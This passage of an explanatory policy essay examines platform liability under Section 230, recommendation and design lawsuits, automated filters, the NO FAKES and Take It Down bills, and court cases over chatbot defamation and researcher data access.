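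Another kind of law would restrict the amplification of speech that is harmful but legal, such as medical misinformation. Someone would have to define that category and settle disputes about it. Facebook has acted on two billion items in six months, far more than any regulator could review. The Supreme Court has allowed special rules for radio and cable television, partly because broadcasts reach children and people who did not choose to hear them. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), it refused to extend the reasoning about broadcasting to the internet. Keller concedes that *Reno* assumed people had to look for indecent material, which is less true of a site that recommends videos. She still thinks such a law would probably fail.

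Congress could instead write rules that apply regardless of what a post says. It could require feeds to show the newest posts first, but then anyone could fill the feed by posting constantly, and platforms could no longer demote material that nearly breaks their rules. Requiring that order would also replace the platform's editorial choices with the government's. Keller sees more promise in a "circuit breaker" that limits how fast any post can spread, though it would also slow breaking news, including videos like the one of George Floyd's death.

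Keller prefers options from privacy and competition law. Users could stop a platform from ranking posts by their past clicks, or choose among competing ranking services. She argues that clicks reveal impulses more than considered choices, so people given more control might choose better material. She doubts that advertising is the main cause of sensational content, since false stories also spread on WhatsApp, which had neither advertisements nor ranking at the time.

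### Recommendations in court

The Supreme Court first considered recommendations in 2023. The families of people killed in Islamic State attacks had sued Google, Twitter and Facebook, partly because the companies' software recommended the group's material. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the justices unanimously held that the companies had not aided the attack in that case, because they had treated the group's posts like any others. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the Court said this ruling largely defeated the claims against YouTube and declined to interpret Section 230. *A No-Decision Decision*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, notes that this left in place the protection lower courts had given to recommendations.

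In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), platforms challenged Florida and Texas laws that limited their power to moderate. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority said that choosing and ordering posts for a feed such as Facebook's is expression that the First Amendment protects. It left open whether this also applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

Two months later, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, a federal appeals court applied this reasoning against a platform. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson had died after trying a choking "challenge" from a video that TikTok recommended to her. The court reasoned that if a feed is the platform's own expression, its recommendations are not information that somebody else provided, so Section 230 does not protect them. The ruling let her mother's suit proceed but did not decide whether TikTok was liable. The judges suggested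 that the answer might be different if Nylah had searched for the video herself.

If a feed and the videos in it are separate pieces of speech, a company can consistently call the feed its own speech when it wants protection from regulation and a video somebody else's speech when a parent sues. *Anderson* is appealing because those two positions look contradictory. Keller's 2021 essay compares a feed to an anthology, in which the editor's selection is one work and each author's essay is another. A newspaper's choice of letters is also expression, and Section 230 exists to stop courts from treating platforms as newspapers. Under *Anderson*'s reasoning, a review site could lose its immunity for promoting careful reviews over abusive ones, much as Prodigy did in 1995. The Future of Free Speech's *I Built This Algo Brick by Brick* (2025) likewise treats the First Amendment and Section 230 as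 working together to protect ranking. In 2025 another appeals court held that Section 230 did protect Facebook's recommendations, so whether a platform is immune now depends partly on where the plaintiff sues.

### Which design rules are acceptable

Newer laws and lawsuits often refer to a platform's "design" or "risks" rather than to speech. In her 2026 testimony, Keller divided these rules into three groups.

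- **Acceptable:** limits on collecting and using personal data, and requirements to describe privacy practices accurately. These usually don't affect what anyone may say.
- **Suspect:** rules that regulate speech under another name. Her main example is California's Age Appropriate Design Code, parts of which a federal appeals court blocked because they made companies "censors for the State". She puts laws that tell platforms which lawful posts to promote or demote in the same group.
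- **Unsettled:** rules about autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications. Courts are still deciding whether Section 230 or the First Amendment protects these features, and whether they break any law.

The advocacy group Public Knowledge proposes a test for such claims in *A Policy Primer for Free Expression and Content Moderation, Part III*. If a claim has to refer to particular harmful content, it is really about speech. By that test, a complaint that a site recommended videos about dieting is about speech, but a complaint that its notifications wake children at 3 a.m. is not. Endless scrolling is harder to classify. Tech Policy Press' *KOSA’s Path Forward* argues that limiting it need not restrict speech, because a teenager can still find anything on a site without the feature. But people only keep scrolling if they like what they see, and it may be impossible to measure the feature's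 harm without considering the posts.

In *Regulating platform risk and design* (2024), Keller questioned a version of ChatGPT customised for platform regulation to show how companies might read vague design rules. She asked what content she would have to keep from children under the Kids Online Safety Act, then a bill in Congress. It listed nine categories, including violence and hate speech. The Constitution protects much of the listed content. Asked about risks to "civic discourse" under the DSA, the chatbot advised her to act against "harmful content" and to monitor posts proactively, although EU law forbids governments to require general monitoring. It did not mention that these duties apply only to platforms with more than 45 million EU users. When the lawyer Graham Smith challenged the advice on monitoring and cited EU case law, the chatbot eventually withdrew it.

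Keller's exercise with the chatbot shows that "delete more" is an easy reading of these laws to reach. She worries that a hurried employee would reach it too, with or without a chatbot. But a chatbot's answer is not evidence of what a law requires, and Keller acknowledged that this one might have confused early drafts with later ones. Her question about children was also leading, because it assumed that the bill required platforms to block some content. Testing her concern would mean giving compliance staff the same laws with neutral questions and seeing what they decided to remove.

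### The verdict in *K.G.M. v. Meta*

Keller advised Congress to wait for the courts to rule on the unsettled features before legislating. A week later, on March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a suit by a 20-year-old woman, K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. The jury also found that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her, and awarded $3 million in damages plus $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

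Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to grant Google and Meta a new trial in June. She held that Section 230 doesn't address the companies' design choices and noted that the jury was repeatedly told not to consider content, according to The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026). Meta told MediaPost that the plaintiff's theory was an attempt to get around Section 230 and the First Amendment (*Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), and the appeals still appear to be pending.

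The verdict weakens the claim that Section 230 leaves people harmed by platforms with no remedy, because K.G.M. reached a jury without a change to the statute. The verdict may also go further than Keller would accept. The R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* (2026) notes that the woman blamed recommendations as well as autoplay and endless scrolling. If the appeals court treats recommending videos as mere design, plaintiffs could use the same argument against almost any decision about what to show people.

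Thousands of similar suits could depend on the outcome, though the verdict won't help every plaintiff. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reported that a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims. Waiting for the courts gives Congress better information, but children keep using the features at issue in the meantime.

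### Compliance and middleware

Even a rule that survives in court can change how platforms treat speech. In *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform*, Keller argues that content moderation is coming to resemble compliance work at a bank, with standard procedures, records and outside audits. The DSA, for example, makes the largest platforms pay for a yearly audit. An auditor can easily check how quickly a site answered complaints about reviews, but not whether a particular review deserved to stay up. A site that wants a clean audit therefore has reason to prefer simple rules that staff can apply quickly and consistently. This creates some tension in Keller's work, because the notices, explanations and appeals she recommends to protect authors also produce much of the paperwork.

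Keller's preferred alternative is middleware, meaning competing outside services that let users choose who ranks or moderates what they see on a platform. One person might choose a feed arranged by their church and another a feed from Fox News, while both stayed in touch with the same friends. In *Lawful but Awful?*, written when Elon Musk was trying to buy Twitter, she favoured middleware over common carriage rules, which would force platforms to carry lawful speech. With middleware, the government doesn't decide which lawful speech people see, and if an author loses an audience, it is because readers chose a different filter. Section 230 already protects companies that supply tools for blocking unwanted material. Platforms might still argue that a law forcing them to admit outside services violated their rights, but Keller thinks they could lose.

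Privacy is a harder problem because an outside service that arranges one user's feed needs to see posts by that user's friends, who may have shared them privately and never agreed to give them to another company. Facebook once let outside developers collect data in roughly this way, and some of it reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Limiting middleware to public posts would avoid much of the danger but leave out a large part of what people read on social networks.

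Moderation is also expensive, since it takes people who understand many languages and local disputes, and every competing service would have to repeat some of the work. The platform could reduce the cost by removing illegal material for everyone and leaving the rest to middleware. Bluesky, a social network that began as a Twitter project, already lets users choose feeds and moderation labels made by outsiders. But most of its posts are public, so it avoids the worst of the privacy problem.

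Middleware also does little for people who are harmed when others read a post. The restaurant owner could hide the review about rats from his own screen, but his customers would still see it.

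## Automated filters and generative AI

The restaurant owner may want the claim about rats permanently removed for everyone. Under notice and takedown, he has to complain again each time somebody reposts it. Courts and lawmakers have therefore turned to filters, software that automatically detects content and blocks or flags it.

### How filters work

A matching filter finds copies of material that somebody has already judged. Software reduces the banned file to a short code, called a hash or fingerprint, and adds the code to a list. When a user uploads something, the filter computes its code and checks it against the list. The simplest codes change completely if one pixel changes, so platforms also use codes that still match after cropping or compression. These catch more altered copies but are more likely to match files that aren't copies.

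A classifying filter evaluates material that nobody has reviewed. Developers train it on examples that people have labelled, and it scores each new post by how closely the post resembles the forbidden examples. The platform chooses the score at which it blocks a post.

Matching can identify a file reliably, but it can't determine why someone posted it. In *Internet Platforms*, Keller gives the example of an Islamic State video, which looks the same in a recruiter's post and in a news report. She thinks this is probably why YouTube's filters took down the channel of a British human rights group that was documenting war crimes in Syria. Matching also spreads any mistake in the list of banned files. If a moderator wrongly adds a lawful photograph, the filter blocks it for every user on every platform that shares the list. Twelve platforms were already sharing a list of extremist material in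 2018.

Another problem for classification is that illegal posts are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that users upload a million posts, 1,000 of them illegal, and that a filter blocks 99% of the illegal posts and 1% of the lawful ones. It blocks 990 illegal posts and 9,990 lawful ones. The filter is right about 99% of all posts, but 91% of the posts it blocks are lawful. If a tenth of the uploads were illegal, the same filter would block 99,000 illegal posts and 9,000 lawful ones.

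In her essay, Keller cites research in which language filters were 70–80% accurate, and concludes that they take down the wrong thing one time in four or five. That doesn't follow, because accuracy counts every decision, including correct decisions to leave a post up. Where illegal posts are rare, the share of removals that are wrong could be much higher than she suggests.

### Orders to remove "equivalent" posts

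In 2016 a Facebook user called the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek a "lousy traitor" and a "corrupt oaf", and Austrian courts found the post unlawful. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that a national court may order a platform to remove identical posts, whoever wrote them. The order may also cover "equivalent" posts, which make the same accusation in slightly different words. EU law forbids imposing a general duty to monitor on platforms, but the court did not regard searching for one specified accusation as general monitoring. The court required the order to be precise enough that the platform could rely on automated tools instead of assessing each post itself.

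There are good reasons for such orders. Without one, Glawischnig-Piesczek would have had to go back to court whenever somebody changed a few words. And a judge had already found the accusation illegal, which is the safeguard many free-expression groups want.

Keller objected in a 2020 article that the court had decided the case under the eCommerce Directive without weighing the fundamental rights of other users, whose posts a filter would scan and sometimes remove. If a judge found the claim about rats false and ordered the site to remove equivalent posts, a filter might also catch a news report on the judgment, a customer's defence of the restaurant and the diner's own apology, because all three would mention the restaurant and the rats. The judge would not have seen these posts, so the site would either have to make the assessments that the court wanted to spare it or remove some lawful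 posts.

### Filter errors and newer models

Automated enforcement appears to make many mistakes, judging by platforms' own figures. In the first half of 2021, YouTube's copyright-matching system, Content ID, made more than 722 million claims. Users disputed fewer than 1% of them and won about 60% of those disputes, or about 2.2 million mistaken claims. In January 2025, Meta estimated that one or two of every ten posts it removed might not have broken its rules. Meta's estimate includes decisions by people as well as software, and neither company measured how much lawful speech it removed to avoid liability.

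Unlike older filters, large language models can read a post together with its caption, the surrounding discussion and the rule. In *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes gave seven moderation systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups of people. The systems often disagreed about the same sentence. When a slur appeared in a harmless sentence, some took the context into account, but others flagged the slur anyway.

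Those models are now old, and current ones probably handle context better. That would help with the news report about the terrorist video, but not with determining whether there were rats in the kitchen.

### The NO FAKES bill

Generative AI has given people a new reason to complain to platforms. Anyone can now make a realistic fake video of a chef admitting that the restaurant has rats, or a song in the voice of a singer who never recorded it. The song may not damage the singer's reputation, so she may have no defamation claim, but it could compete with her own work.

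The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give everyone a federal right to decide who may use a digital replica of them, meaning a highly realistic computer-generated imitation of their voice or appearance. The right could last up to 70 years after death, but heirs would have to show continuing use to keep it beyond the first ten. The bill counts as intellectual property law, so Section 230 would not protect platforms from claims under it.

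The recording industry and the actors' union have led the campaign for such a law, according to *NO FAKES Act*, the law professor Justin Hughes's essay on the 2024 bill. The bill's sponsors don't want to stop replicas made with the person's consent. At the hearing published as the U.S. Senate's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, the chair praised AI for letting the country singer Randy Travis share his talent with the world again. YouTube backed the 2025 version as a clear legal framework for dealing with misleading imitations. It already has advanced matching software, so the bill's filtering duty would cost it less than it would cost a new competitor.

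Performers would not necessarily keep control of their replicas. The Regulatory Review's *Reintroduced No FAKES Act Still Needs Revision* (2025) argued that the previous version did not guarantee them that control. The 2026 text bars living people from selling their replica rights outright and generally limits their licences to ten years. But an exclusive licence needs only a "reasonably specific" description of the intended uses, and the time limit does not apply to licences governed by union agreements that cover replicas.

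#### Takedown and keep-down

After a valid complaint, a platform would have to remove the replica as soon as feasible. A site that mainly hosts users' uploads would also have to remove later uploads of the same work that match its fingerprint, which the bill defines as a code that is practically certain to distinguish one file from another. This duty is narrower than David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes. He writes that platforms would have to find all current and future content containing the replica.

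Even perfect matching would remove some lawful posts, however. The bill exempts commentary, so someone could lawfully repost the chef's fake confession with a caption exposing it as fake. But the file would still match, because its fingerprint doesn't include the caption.

The bill exempts only news, documentary and biographical works, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody, and "fleeting or negligible" uses, along with advertisements for such works. Several of these exceptions apply only if the use is "bona fide", and commentary and satire must also be "consistent with the public interest". Inserra objects that the First Amendment contains no such conditions. He reports that Senator Peter Welch said the bill was needed to stop an AI-made advertisement attacking a Vermont congresswoman, because it "was not satire". A political attack might still qualify as criticism, but the platform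 would have to decide that, and labelling the video as AI-generated would not be a defence.

A platform that tried in good faith to comply would owe at least $25,000 for each work it wrongly left up, and one that made no such effort could owe up to $750,000. Inserra cites an industry estimate that about 1,300 uploads could cost one service more than $1 billion, which assumes the highest rate for every upload. At the good-faith rate, the total would be about $33 million. A platform that removed everything it was notified about would owe nothing.

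The bill limits damages for a platform that reasonably but wrongly believed a clip was not a digital replica. It offers no such relief to a platform that reasonably but wrongly believed the clip was satire, even though recognizing satire takes human judgment and software may be able to detect replicas.

#### Objections and the 2026 changes

Keller criticizes the bill in the title of an August 2025 working paper that Stanford Law School lists among her publications, *The NO FAKES Bill: A Terrible Speech Law for Our Times*. The paper predates the bill's current text. Authors Alliance complained in *NO FAKES 2025* (2025) that the version then before Congress gave authors no way to send a counter-notice, so they would have had to go to court to restore their work.

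The sponsors have since added a way for users to contest removals "to better protect Americans' free speech rights", according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*. The process is hard to use. The person who posted the material must sign before a notary, make a statement under penalty of perjury and disclose an address, whereas the complainant can sign electronically. The platform may still refuse to restore the post. If it agrees, it must wait at least 14 days to do so, and the post would come down again if the complainant sued.

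The bill is tougher on dishonest complaints. Anyone who sends a notice without considering in good faith whether an exception applies could owe the person who posted the material at least $25,000. That is a real deterrent only if some of the people whose posts are targeted are willing to sue.

Critics also object to how easily a complainant could identify an anonymous user. A court clerk, not a judge, would issue the subpoena, and the complainant would need little more than a copy of the notice and a sworn statement of purpose. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) said a similar power in the 2025 version would unmask users on the "say so" of the person allegedly replicated. US copyright law already has this procedure, but it is more dangerous here because a politician could use it to identify an anonymous critic.

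The rule on AI tools is less threatening than some opponents suggest. FIRE, a free-speech group, warns that it could apply to open-source developers whose models sometimes produce a face resembling a real person. Under the 2026 text, a tool's maker is liable only if the tool is mainly designed to make unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. The maker of a general image generator should therefore not be liable, though a small developer might have to pay a lawyer to establish this.

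The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the bill in June 2026 (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on September 30, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). As of early December, it still appears to be stalled, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the term ends in January 2027.

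### The Take It Down Act

Congress has already passed a narrower law, the Take It Down Act, which covers non-consensual intimate images, whether real or AI-made. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. *As deepfakes proliferate legal protections struggle to keep pace*, from the law firm Haynes Boone, notes that only two members of Congress voted against the bill, but also reports concerns about vague wording and selective enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission.

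In some ways the act protects the person who posted the image less than NO FAKES would. It provides no counter-notice, sets no special penalty for false requests, and protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith. A moderator also can't tell from a picture whether the subject consented. But the harm to a victim grows with every hour the image stays up, and few contributions to public debate depend on intimate images, whereas replicas of politicians are a natural form of satire. The case for fast removal is therefore much stronger for the images this act covers than for digital replicas in general.

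### Who is responsible for a chatbot's words

Section 230 gives companies immunity only for information that someone else provided, and it is unclear who provides a chatbot's answer. Under the law, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is its provider, so a company even partly responsible for its chatbot's answer has no immunity for it.

Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, have said it doesn't cover generative AI. The technology policy scholar Matt Perault reached a similar conclusion in 2023, arguing that courts would probably find that a language model at least helps to develop what it produces. The lawyer Jess Miers disagreed, comparing chatbots to search engines and autocomplete, which also rework other people's material in response to what a user types.

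Miers's argument is strongest where a chatbot accurately summarises an article. If the article is defamatory, the false claim came from its author, much as it would in a search result. Her argument is much weaker where the chatbot invents the claim. If someone asks about the restaurant and the chatbot makes up a report of rats, neither the user nor any earlier author made that claim.

*Walters v. OpenAI* arose from an answer ChatGPT gave a journalist in 2023, which falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without considering Section 230, which the company had not invoked. The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and the journalist soon established that the story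 was false. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any damage.

OpenAI won under ordinary defamation law, which supports Keller's general point that many claims fail even without immunity. But AI companies could still lose similar cases if a reader believes a false answer and acts on it.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. The company relied on the First Amendment instead of Section 230. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and said she was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will rule on either law in this case. Keller's written testimony to the Senate in March 2026 does not address chatbots.

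### Who may collect public data

Outsiders need platforms' data to find out how often filters and takedown rules remove lawful speech. The DSA requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to publicly available data for studying certain risks to society in the EU. These researchers need not work at a university, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. In an October 2025 article, Keller examined who may collect such data.

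Platforms have often resisted researchers' access to public data, and many ban scraping, the automated copying of public pages, in their terms of service. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had scraped posts for a report on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its criticism. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA, partly because it had obstructed this kind of access.

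AI companies also scrape public posts to train their models, and platforms now have a commercial reason to stop them. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for allegedly taking its users' posts without permission. Researchers counting deleted posts may use much the same software as AI companies, and a login wall or a limit on page views stops both. Google and OpenAI have paid Reddit for access, which few independent researchers could afford.
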